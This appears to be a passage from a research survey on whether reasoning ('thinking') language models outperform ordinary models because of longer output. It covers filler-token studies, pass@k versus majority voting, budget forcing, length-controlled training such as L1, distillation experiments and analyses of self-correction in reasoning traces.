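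The two validators differed in whether they accepted concise or verbose rewrites more often. The second is a statistical classifier that uses the structure of the calculation and several other features, including relative length. On GSM8K rewrites by Qwen3-32B, it accepted 28.8% of concise versions and only 12.9% of verbose ones. The LLM judge accepted verbose versions more often than concise ones, by 2 to 34 points depending on the benchmark. The estimated benefit was three to four times larger under the classifier, perhaps because the few verbose rewrites it accepted were unusually clear. Counting only the rewrites both accepted roughly halved the effects, and many of the weaker effects fell close to zero.

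The results also depended on which model wrote the rewrites. On GSM8K, OLMo gained 0.6 points from its own verbose rewrites and 4.1 from those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Better prose may explain the difference, but Qwen3-32B's verbose rewrites were typically 17–45% longer, and a stronger model may also add helpful details that a validator misses. Three of the four tested models, the shared rewriter and the main judge all belong to the Qwen family. The LLM judge agreed only moderately with Claude Sonnet (Cohen's kappa of 0.586).

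Supplied rewrites are also unlike a model's normal reasoning. In a pilot test, all 335 verbose rewrites failed at the first token when researchers compared them with what the model would have written itself. The first experiment avoids this problem, while the second controls the calculation more closely. Both found small effects on mathematics, which is reassuring. In a further test on 300 problems, researchers shortened models' own reasoning from about 300 words to 27 while preserving its calculations, and detected no loss of accuracy. The sample was large enough to reveal a collapse in accuracy, but could have missed a loss of a few points.

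### Filler of the same length

If longer reasoning helps because it adds computation, meaningless text should help too. To test this on GSM8K, Wang and Reid had Qwen3-32B rewrite the benchmark's correct solutions as reasoning traces of four lengths, averaging from 19 to 285 words. They removed the final step so that the model being tested couldn't copy the answer. They also padded the 19-word version with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The padded version was meant to match the longest one but came to only about 119 words, so the fairest comparison is with the 139-word version.

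| Model | Padded version minus concise version | 139 words of reasoning minus padded version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Padding changed accuracy by at most 5 points, and reasoning of similar length gave higher accuracy than padding for every model. Adding the two columns gives the benefit of the 139-word version over the concise 19-word one, which ranges from 1 point for Qwen3-30B-A3B to almost 30 for Mistral-7B. These gains are larger than those from the validated rewrites. This experiment had no validators to reject versions that added content, so the longer text may have explained steps that the concise version left out. The concise version raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over no reasoning, although part of that gain came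 from giving the model correct intermediate results. Replacing a correct step with a wrong one lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 points, which shows that the models were using the content of the reasoning.

Filler can raise a model's accuracy under some conditions. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a very small model to decide whether a list contains three entries whose sum is a multiple of ten. On lists of 12 entries, the model scored 66%, close to guessing, when it had to answer immediately, and 100% when a row of dots came before the answer. At each dot, the model can add a different pair of entries, and a later layer can check whether a third entry completes the sum.

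This works because the pairs don't depend on one another. The model can process all the dots in parallel, but it can't write down a result at one dot and read it back at the next. Written reasoning lets it do this, so it can support longer chains of dependent steps than filler can. The ability was also hard to learn. On a slightly longer version of the task, a model trained only with dots stayed at about 71%. To learn to use the dots, the model also needed training examples with the sums for every pair written out. Examples in which each step depended on earlier results didn't help in most runs. Pfau and colleagues note that large models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from filler on ordinary benchmarks.

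Many newer models do gain from added filler. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025) reports that adding a sequence of counting numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems that it had to answer without reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports gains on arithmetic for many other recent models, though not for GLM-5. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), inserting blank characters raised small instruct models' scores on multiple-choice questions by up to 12.4 points, but inserting more than 64 of the special tokens normally used for padding badly lowered most models' scores.

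These results are consistent with Wang and Reid's near-zero effect if filler mainly helps models that have no written reasoning. Wang and Reid's models already had a short solution to read, so the extra computation could add less. A thinking model is in a similar position because it writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer. The comparison isn't conclusive, since Wang and Reid tested filler on older or smaller models than Claude Opus 4.5.

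### Asking for more steps, or fewer words

Earlier evidence that longer reasoning helps came from prompts that changed how a model reasons. In *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) added steps to the worked examples in a prompt, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.8% to 78.8%. When the prompt had no worked examples, adding "you must think more steps" to the usual request for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 64.1% to 76.1%.

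Jin and colleagues describe these changes as adding length without new information, but the extra steps include writing an equation, summarising progress and checking whether the answer is reasonable. A model that imitates these steps reasons more as well as writing more. The reported gains are somewhat optimistic because they come from the number of steps that worked best on each benchmark.

The paper also claims that length matters more than correctness, because mistakes in the worked examples did little harm on arithmetic. However, the mistakes were mild. In one example, a line reads 10 + 8 = 48, but the next line gives the correct sum, 10 + 38 = 48, so a model can still easily learn the method. The mistakes were also only in the examples. When Wang and Reid put errors in the reasoning for the question itself, performance clearly dropped.

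A more recent paper, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026), appears to show the reverse. When four large models were asked for brief answers, their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5% as their median response fell from 197 tokens to 78. They scored 61.7% when asked for the answer alone, so a little reasoning still helped. The accuracy of three small models fell only slightly, from 84.4% to about 81%.

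Those scores come from 115 of 1,485 problems, which Hakim selected because small models had beaten large ones on them by more than 5 points. The large models had thus already done badly on these problems. The experiment also used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most probable next token, so the original prompt would reproduce the same mistakes. Almost any change of prompt could then raise the large models' scores, since they had many wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to lose. Selection is probably not the whole explanation, because the small models lost less than they should have if the result were due to chance alone. But Hakim also chose four large models with an unusually wide gap on these problems, and calls the estimated reduction in that gap an upper bound.

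Answer format is another likely cause. Of the 115 problems, 68 are multiple-choice. For these, the ordinary prompt gave only the question and the word "Answer", while the brief prompt asked for "just the letter and ONE sentence explanation". The grading program searched for a letter, so the brief prompt told the models to answer in a form the program could read. In a check of 200 random responses, answer extraction was 98.5% accurate, but the remaining errors could easily be concentrated in problems selected for odd results.

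The 13 GSM8K problems offer a cleaner comparison, because the brief prompt asked for a short solution without specifying an answer format. With that prompt, the small models' 13.1-point lead became a 7.7-point lead for the large models. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, where both prompts asked for a yes or no, the small models' lead hardly changed. None of the seven models was a thinking model. Hakim also didn't test brevity on the other 1,370 problems, where shorter reasoning might have lowered the large models' accuracy.

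## Does the lead survive when both models may write the same amount?

When researchers give thinking and ordinary models the same number of tokens, the thinking models' lead mostly disappears on easier benchmarks such as MATH-500. On harder ones such as AIME, it usually survives unless the limit is so tight that the thinking model can't finish. The size of the remaining lead depends on how researchers equalise the tokens and whether each model has to settle on a single answer.

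### Three ways to equalise the output

The simplest way to test this is to cap both models at the same length. In a common version called budget forcing, the system ends the reasoning at the limit and makes the model give a final answer immediately. This avoids blank answers, but the cutoff comes without warning and may interrupt the thinking model halfway through a calculation.

Researchers can also let the model that writes less answer each problem several times. If a thinking model writes 8,000 tokens per problem and an ordinary model writes 1,000, the ordinary model gets eight attempts. This doesn't cut either model off, but the ordinary model can't build on its earlier attempts, and researchers have to decide how to score eight answers.

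The other option is to train a thinking model to keep to a length stated in the prompt, so it can plan a short solution from the start. The drawback is that the extra training may improve the model in other ways.

Asking a model to keep to a length doesn't work well if it hasn't been trained to do so. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, told Qwen3-14B its token limit and asked for concise reasoning. The traces got 12–17% shorter, but their length hardly varied with the stated limit. The median trace on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question, stayed between 881 and 929 tokens as the limit rose from 512 to 16,384.

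### One right answer among k

The usual score for repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Researchers sample n responses to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k responses picked at random from the n are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

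Suppose a model answers a problem ten times and gets it right twice, so its pass@1 is 20%. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten responses, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. By the same calculation, pass@5 is 78%.

Majority voting is stricter because only the most common answer counts. If three of the eight wrong responses agree with one another and the rest all differ, the wrong answer wins the vote by three to two, while pass@10 counts the problem as solved. More samples in the same proportions would not fix this, because the vote would become more likely to pick the wrong answer even as pass@k approached 100%.

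Pass@k measures whether a model can reach the right answer at all, while voting shows whether a user without the answer key could find it. The difference disappears when a program can check every attempt, as with formal proofs. On ordinary mathematics problems, pass@k relies on the answer key to recognise the right answer, which is part of what a thinking model has to do itself inside its trace.

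Pass@k also rewards variety. In an invented test of two problems, a trained model always solves one and never the other, while a base model solves each 20% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the trained model leads by 50% to 20%. With four attempts, the base model leads by 59% to 50%, and with ten it reaches 89% while the trained model stays at 50%.

### Skipping the trace

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with and without thinking. To skip the thinking, they filled the model's reasoning block with a sentence saying that it had finished thinking, so it went straight to its written solution. On one AIME problem, this cut the response from 6,099 tokens to 373. In the long response, the model reached the correct answer of 25 fairly early, expressed doubt about it, and then spent much of the trace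 solving an equation numerically before confirming it.

With no limit on length, skipping the trace reduced token use by a factor of 2.0 to 5.1. Accuracy on two formal-proof benchmarks hardly changed. On the mathematics and coding benchmarks, the model did worse without the trace on a single attempt but caught up when allowed the most attempts tested, 64 on the smaller benchmarks and 16 on the larger ones.

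Ma and colleagues then measured how much the model wrote without the trace and used budget forcing to cap the normal version slightly below that length. At about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, which is easier than AIME, the model scored 51.3% without the trace and 28.9% with it. Below about 3,000 tokens, the model generally did better without the trace, regardless of how many attempts it was allowed. At around 3,500 tokens, the normal version did better with one attempt but worse with two or more.

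The next table compares pass@k with majority voting over the same responses.

| Benchmark | Token limit | Pass@k, with trace | Pass@k, trace skipped | Vote, with trace | Vote, trace skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 2,400 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 3,000 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.1% | 55.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 3,500 | 73.3% | 77.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 3,500 | 40.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 33.3% |

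Skipping the thinking trace gives a higher pass@k score in every comparison, but the lead shrinks or reverses when the model has to choose one answer by vote. On OlympiadBench, skipping the trace scores lower in the vote. On AIME 2025, its lead falls from almost 14 points on pass@k to 3.3 in the vote, which is one problem out of 30. Raising the AIME limit to 4,000 tokens cuts the pass@k lead to 7.7 points and leaves the vote tied at 36.7%.

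The result is more useful for formal proofs, because the Lean proof checker can pick out a correct attempt. On the MiniF2F benchmark, repeated short attempts proved 36.4% of the statements with about 190,000 tokens in total, while single full-length attempts proved 34.8% with about 744,000. The difference in accuracy could be chance, but the short attempts used only about a quarter of the tokens. Ma and colleagues also report a ninefold cut in latency on OlympiadBench at slightly higher accuracy. That figure counts only the longest of several parallel responses, so it isn't a ninefold saving in tokens.

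Without its trace, the thinking model still has the weights it got from training on long reasoning, and it can still reason at some length in its solution. Ma and colleagues also tested Qwen-32B-Instruct, an instruct model with the same architecture. With more attempts, the instruct model closed the gap on AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench. On both years of AIME and on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, it stayed well behind the thinking model, with or without the trace. This comparison gave the models equal attempts, not equal tokens, but it suggests that on hard problems the training gives an advantage that doesn't depend on the long trace.

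### Base models with hundreds of attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest challenge to the idea that models trained with RLVR reason better. It compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on six mathematics benchmarks from GSM8K to AIME 2024. The trained models scored higher with a single attempt, in one case by nearly 30 points. As the number of attempts per problem rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

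Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of problems it can solve. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a plausible reason. Standard RLVR learns from the model's own successful attempts, so a problem the model never solves during training provides nothing to reinforce.

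Yue and colleagues gave both models the same number of attempts, not tokens. If the trained model wrote longer responses, matching tokens would have given the base model extra attempts and let it catch up sooner. But a base model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right, so the trained model's reliability on the first attempt is a real improvement, even if training adds no new solutions.

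The exception was the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which scored well above its base model at every k. This fits the 2026 steering experiment, which also suggested that distillation teaches a model new reasoning steps.

### Requiring valid reasoning

A large k also gives a model many chances to be right by luck. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, yet a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts, compared with 6% in 64 attempts.

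*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. Its score, CoT-Pass@k, uses the same formula, but c is now the number of attempts that meet both conditions. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning.

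The base model caught up on the ordinary score, as Yue and colleagues had found, but on CoT-Pass@k the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The lead was largest on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data was collected. The gap was much smaller on the easier MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model could solve most of those problems properly within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

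The grader is the weak point. Wen and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter thinking model to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and complete. They ran it several times on each response and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Still, like other judges of written arguments, the grader may mistake a terse solution for an incomplete one, and a score meant to measure reasoning would then partly measure style.

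Yue and colleagues also checked whether the models had reached correct answers by luck. They read the correct responses to AIME 2024 problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. With one ambiguous case left out, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. On GSM8K the figures were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. They found the same crossover on coding problems, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. So luck probably doesn't explain the whole catch-up, but six AIME problems are too few to show how much of it luck does explain.

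Wen and colleagues also argue that rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. The training method compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same problem, and reinforces those above the average. As an invented example, suppose 30% of responses use valid reasoning, which leads to the right answer 80% of the time, while flawed reasoning does so 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Responses with valid reasoning average 0.42 above this and the rest average 0.18 below it, so training makes valid reasoning more common.

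If longer responses are right more often, training will make responses longer, even if the extra words don't help the model get the answers right. A thinking model could therefore become both better at reasoning and needlessly wordy.

Repeated attempts can also erase the lead of instruct models over base models. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared the two at pass@20. On GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama3-70B scored 95.4% and the instruct version 91.5%. Without worked examples, the base model's lead grew to almost 33 points. On MATH-500, the instruct version led by 7.2 points under one grading program and 3.6 under another.

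However, Munjal and colleagues sampled the two kinds of model differently. The base models' answers branched into different first tokens, which encourages varied solutions, while the instruct models' answers came from ordinary random sampling. Since varied solutions tend to raise pass@k, some of the base models' advantage may come from the sampling.

### Thinking on and off with equal totals

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-thinking model built on the same backbone. Both models in each pair got the same total token budget, so the one that wrote less per attempt could make more attempts.

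On MATH-500, the thinking and non-thinking models had similar pass@k scores, but the thinking models led on AIME 2024 and by more on AIME 2025. Harder problems may need the longer reasoning, or, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, the models may have seen the older problems in training. People did better on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, which suggests that it wasn't harder, yet the models did worse on it. If a non-thinking model can recall an answer, a few short attempts may be enough to produce it. In that case, the older benchmarks understate how much thinking helps on new problems.

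Althoubi's results for Qwen3-8B allow a rough check of this pattern. The model scored 72.2% on AIME problems with thinking on and 19.4% with it off. With thinking on, it wrote about 16,000 tokens per problem, enough for about three attempts without thinking, which took about 5,000 tokens each. At an average accuracy of 19.4%, the chance that at least one of three attempts is right (pass@3) can't exceed 1 − (1 − 0.194)³, or 48%. That limit assumes every problem is equally hard for the model, and the true figure is lower because some are much harder than others. So even if someone picked out the right answer whenever it appeared, three attempts without thinking would score at least 24 points below one attempt with it.

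The same calculation is useless on MATH-500, where Qwen3-8B scored 84.5% with thinking off. The ceiling for three attempts is therefore 99.6%, above the 95.7% it scored with thinking on. A tie on this benchmark may only reflect the lack of room to improve.

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, so that they could vary difficulty without the risk of memorised answers. On small puzzles, the non-thinking models did as well as the thinking ones or better, with fewer tokens. On medium ones, the thinking models did better, and extra attempts didn't close the gap. On large ones, both failed completely.

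The failure on large puzzles is the least informative result, because the solutions are long. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. The experiment's limit of 64,000 tokens would allow fewer than two tokens per move. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, objects that these scores reflect output limits as well as reasoning ability. The objection doesn't affect the results for medium puzzles or for mathematics, where the answers are short.

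### Models trained to keep to a length

Budget forcing may understate what a thinking model can do in a short response, because it interrupts a model that was planning a long one. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter thinking model to plan for the limit. They added "Think for N tokens" to each training problem, with N between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |N − tokens written|

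Missing the target by 1,000 tokens therefore lowers the reward by 0.3, when a correct answer is worth 1. Training with this reward produced L1-Exact. Further training with a different reward produced L1-Max, which treats N as a maximum and can stop early. Under this second reward, a correct answer exactly at the limit gets half the full reward, a shorter one gets more and a longer one gets less.

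At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher than the model it was trained from did under budget forcing. Some of this gap may come from the extra training, but it suggests that an abrupt cutoff lowers scores a lot. Ma and colleagues also used budget forcing, so some of the advantage they found for skipping the trace at low limits probably comes from the cutoff rather than from thinking itself.

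Aggarwal and Welleck then compared L1 with ordinary models at nearly equal average lengths, including Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is the same size as L1, and GPT-4o, which is much larger.

| Model | Average tokens | MATH | AMC | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 752 | 73.4% | 47.5% | 35.4% | 7.7% | 41.0% |
| L1-Exact | 758 | 70.6% | 49.7% | 35.5% | 9.2% | 41.2% |
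| L1-Max | 720 | 78.3% | 55.9% | 38.5% | 11.9% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o | 840 | 78.4% | 51.8% | 42.4% | 10.0% | 45.6% |
| L1-Max, longer setting | 816 | 79.4% | 59.2% | 40.5% | 11.9% | 47.8% |

L1-Exact, a thinking model, has almost no lead over the ordinary model of its own size when both write about 750 tokens on every problem. L1-Max leads by 5 points and slightly beats GPT-4o on average. Unlike L1-Exact, it has the advantage of being able to use fewer tokens on easy problems and more on hard ones. Matching the average length doesn't remove this advantage, and distributing tokens well is arguably part of reasoning ability.

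L1 had also trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems, including past AIME and AMC questions, so its lead over Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct may come partly from practice on similar problems.

On AIME, L1 scores much lower under the short limit. L1-Max got 11.9% with about 860 tokens per problem. Aggarwal and Welleck built it from DeepScaleR, a thinking model that got 38.5% on the previous year's AIME when Tu and colleagues re-tested it and allowed much longer responses. The two years aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large. Aggarwal and Welleck also found that accuracy rose by a similar amount each time the length doubled, and that words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent at 4,096 tokens as at 512. Forcing equal short lengths therefore seems to remove most of the lead on hard problems, because it cuts the work that produced the lead.

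Developers have since applied the method to other models. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with the same two rewards and with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. This range would allow comparisons at lengths better suited to hard problems.

### Stopping the trace partway

Another approach is to check how good the model's answer is at each point in a single trace. Carlon and colleagues stopped traces at fixed lengths, closed the reasoning block and took the option the model gave the highest probability. If the model had already finished, they used its own answer.

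On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B got 50.4% right with no reasoning, 60.0% when its reasoning was cut off at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192. It scored 76.8% with no cutoff, so almost all the gain came within the first 8,192 tokens. Replacing the partial reasoning with reasoning of the same length from another question lowered accuracy by about 18 points, averaged over the cutoffs. The model was therefore using information about the question in its reasoning, and the extra computation alone could not have produced the gain.

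They also compared effort settings in gpt-oss, a family of open thinking models from OpenAI. They cut each high-effort response to the length of the finished low- or medium-effort response to the same question. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than the cut-off ones. On its face, this suggests that the shorter style of reasoning is much better for the same number of tokens.

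At a fixed cutoff of 512 tokens, the lower-effort setting scored 2.8 to 19.0 points higher than the high-effort one, mainly because many of its responses had finished while the high-effort ones were still going. When neither had finished, the differences were small and sometimes favoured one setting and sometimes the other. High effort could end up more accurate when allowed to finish. A tight limit therefore favours whichever model answers sooner, and this advantage can easily be mistaken for better reasoning.

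### Is "non-thinking" a clean baseline?

Equal limits don't guarantee equal output, because a model may use only a fraction of what it's allowed. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) ran multiple-choice benchmarks with reasoning budgets of 1,024, 8,192 and 24,576 tokens. At the middle setting, the models used 7–20% of the budget, or roughly 600 to 1,600 tokens. Going from the smallest budget to the middle one raised the limit eightfold, but the models wrote only 342 to 788 more tokens per question and scored 0.5 to 2.1 points higher. The small gain therefore doesn't show that eight times as much reasoning achieves almost nothing.

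Turning reasoning on at all mattered more, but not for every model. It added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4 over a prompt that asked only for the letter of the answer, so these gains include the benefit of writing any reasoning. For eight other models with no reasoning phase, asking for step-by-step reasoning added about 4 to 5 points over the same kind of prompt. An ordinary written explanation might therefore have given GPT-5.4 part of its gain.

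Preet and colleagues confirmed from token counts that those two models wrote no reasoning tokens with the setting off. GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions when the researchers requested no reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no setting to turn reasoning off, so the researchers left GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro out of the comparison.

Instruct models can also write long reasoning as part of their visible answers. Marie (2026), in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, reports that several recent instruct models respond to AIME problems with thousands of tokens of partial attempts and self-questioning. One of them, Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507, scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME than the original Qwen3 version with thinking turned off. Newer training may have improved the model in other ways, so longer reasoning may not explain the whole gain. Qwen3-8B also wrote long answers with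 thinking off, at about 5,000 tokens per AIME problem, which is more than many thinking models write on easier problems.

The usual comparison is harder to interpret on the benchmarks where thinking models lead most, because the "non-thinking" model may also reason for thousands of tokens. When it does, the gap between the two understates what long reasoning contributes. On easy problems the labels are more accurate, because instruct models tend to answer briefly, but thinking models also lead by less. Marie tested instruct models on AIME under several token caps and found that the amount of reasoning they relied on varied widely, even among models of similar size. A "non-thinking" score on a hard benchmark therefore means little without the number of tokens the model wrote.

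## What do thinking models do that a longer ordinary answer does not?

Ordinary models can also write thousands of tokens on a hard problem, so length alone doesn't set thinking models apart. Thinking models correct themselves, test alternatives and express doubt several times as often as ordinary instruct models, but of these, only self-correction is clearly linked to right answers. Training on long reasoning also seems to help a model when it answers briefly.

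### The same questions answered in two ways

Most thinking and ordinary models differ in their training data as well as in how they answer. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) removed much of the difference in training data. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had one teacher model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer each of 1.6 million prompts twice, once with thinking on and once with it off. About 1.3 million of the prompts were general and 300,000 were mathematical. They then trained copies of the same Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one kind of answer or the other.

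The ordinary answers included working as well as a result. For one problem about a limit, the ordinary answer worked through the solution in 1,417 characters, while the reasoning answer took 11,225 to reach the same result. At test time, three language models compared each student's final answer with a reference and ignored the reasoning, so a bias toward long answers could hardly affect the scores.

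The table shows how many percentage points a student gained from training on reasoning answers instead of ordinary ones, using the general prompts.

| Test | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open-ended | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
| Mathematics, multiple-choice | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |
| General, open-ended | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
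| General, multiple-choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |

On open-ended mathematics, the 14B student scored 74.7% after training on reasoning answers and 53.6% after training on ordinary ones. Even the 3B student scored 55.4% after training on reasoning answers, slightly higher than the 14B student trained on ordinary ones.

Reasoning answers did not always help. When the training prompts were all mathematical, the smallest reasoning student did worse than its ordinary counterpart on all four kinds of test. On general open-ended tasks, the reasoning students trailed at every size, by 23.6 points at 0.5B and 1.6 points at 14B. Both groups trained on the same prompts, so the subject matter alone can't explain the gap. The reasoning students presumably still wrote long answers, but they scored lower.

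The experiment holds the prompts, the teacher, the number of examples and the starting models fixed, but the reasoning answers were 5 to 20 times as long. The reasoning students therefore saw far more text in training and wrote far more when tested. The teacher probably also solved more problems with thinking on, as smaller Qwen3 models do, which would mean the reasoning students learned from more accurate answers. Boizard and colleagues nevertheless describe the format of the answers as the only variable.

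Reasoning students take more computation to train and run because their text is longer, and a larger ordinary student using the same amount of computation usually did at least as well. On open-ended mathematics, the 7B ordinary student roughly matched the 1.5B reasoning student, at 45.0% and 43.7%, and its training took 1.6 times less computation. On general multiple-choice tests, the 7B ordinary student did about as well as the 3B reasoning student with a fifth of the training computation. For the same computation, reasoning students were competitive only on open-ended tasks and only from 7B upwards. Even that result is uncertain, because an ordinary student that took as much computation to train as the 14B reasoning student would have to be much larger than 14B, and the experiment did not include one.

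The compute comparison fits the idea that much of the gain comes from extra computation. But a larger model also stores more knowledge, so two student models can reach the same score with the same amount of computation for different reasons.

### Gains that remain when answers stay short

Boizard and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of reasoning from that of length by training student models on a mix of reasoning and ordinary answers. When 25–50% of the mix was reasoning answers, the students did substantially better on mathematics than students trained only on ordinary answers, but their answers stayed short. Above 50%, they almost always wrote long reasoning.

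Writing more at test time therefore can't explain the whole benefit of reasoning data. The students learned something from the long answers that they could apply in short ones. This is the experiment's best evidence against a pure length explanation. But the reported lengths are averages, so a few long answers to hard problems could account for some of the gain, as could more accurate teacher answers.

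In another version, the students trained on ordinary answers first and reasoning answers last. Making the last 25% of examples reasoning answers produced most of the full gain on open-ended mathematics. That was still more than 300,000 of the 1.3 million examples, so the students had plenty of opportunity to learn more than a format. The result could also be evidence for style, since a model can learn a format quickly, and it fits the argument by Venhoff and colleagues that models mostly learn when to use steps they already have.

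*Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) examines reasoning models that reason less often after adapting to a new task. A 10-point fall in how often a model reasoned was associated with a 0.94-point fall in its score on tasks outside the new training. The length of the reasoning had no clear relationship with performance. Forcing a model tuned on ordinary instructions to write a trace didn't restore its performance, which remained 1.05% and 9.89% below the original model's in the two cases reported. A trace apparently helps little unless the model can put useful reasoning in it.

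### Which habits go with right answers

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined what thinking models put in their traces. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks, three with text only and three with images. GPT-4o read each response and marked which of nine behaviours it contained. The researchers then calculated a "Behavioral Lift" for each behaviour b:

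Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

Text responses that contained a self-correction were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 58.9% for those without one, a difference of 12.4 points.

The table shows how often each behaviour appeared on MATH-500, along with its lift across all three text benchmarks.

| Behaviour | Thinking models | Non-thinking models | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
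| Self-correction | 54.6% | 12.5% | +12.4 |
| Testing alternatives | 42.8% | 12.8% | +1.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 43.5% | 8.1% | −13.9 |
| Noticing missing information | 52.6% | 36.8% | +52.7 |
| Confidence that fits the reasoning | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 |
| Using the right domain knowledge | 78.9% | 74.4% | +80.3 |
| Tracking the goal | 80.4% | 81.7% | +52.5 |
| Citing evidence from the question | 86.1% | 91.2% | +49.1 |
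| Planning | 91.2% | 92.3% | +26.3 |

The three habits that differ most between thinking and ordinary models have the lowest lift, and expressing uncertainty is associated with wrong answers. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that thinking training doesn't favour the behaviours most closely associated with correct answers.

The labels probably exaggerate this mismatch, because GPT-4o could see the correct answer when it marked the behaviours. It labelled confidence as well fitted in 84.7% of right responses but only 0.6% of wrong ones. Yet a wrong response that reasons weakly and expresses low confidence also has well-fitted confidence, and this surely happens in more than 0.6% of wrong responses. The label seems to record largely whether the answer was right. The researchers reply that GPT-4o seldom gave this label to right answers with flawed reasoning, but GPT-4o also decided which reasoning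 was flawed. Self-correction is less open to this problem because it leaves visible signs in the text, such as "wait" or "actually".

Lift also mixes easy and hard questions, and models express more doubt on hard ones. To control for this, the researchers sampled eight responses from Qwen3-4B to each of 250 MATH-500 problems and compared only responses to the same problem. In the thinking version, self-correction had a lift of 26.7 points, close to the 30.5 for well-fitted confidence, while testing alternatives had a lift of 4.8 and expressing uncertainty 0.6. So for this model at least, thinking training did amplify one habit that predicts right answers well. In the instruct version, self-correction had a lift of only 7.8 points.

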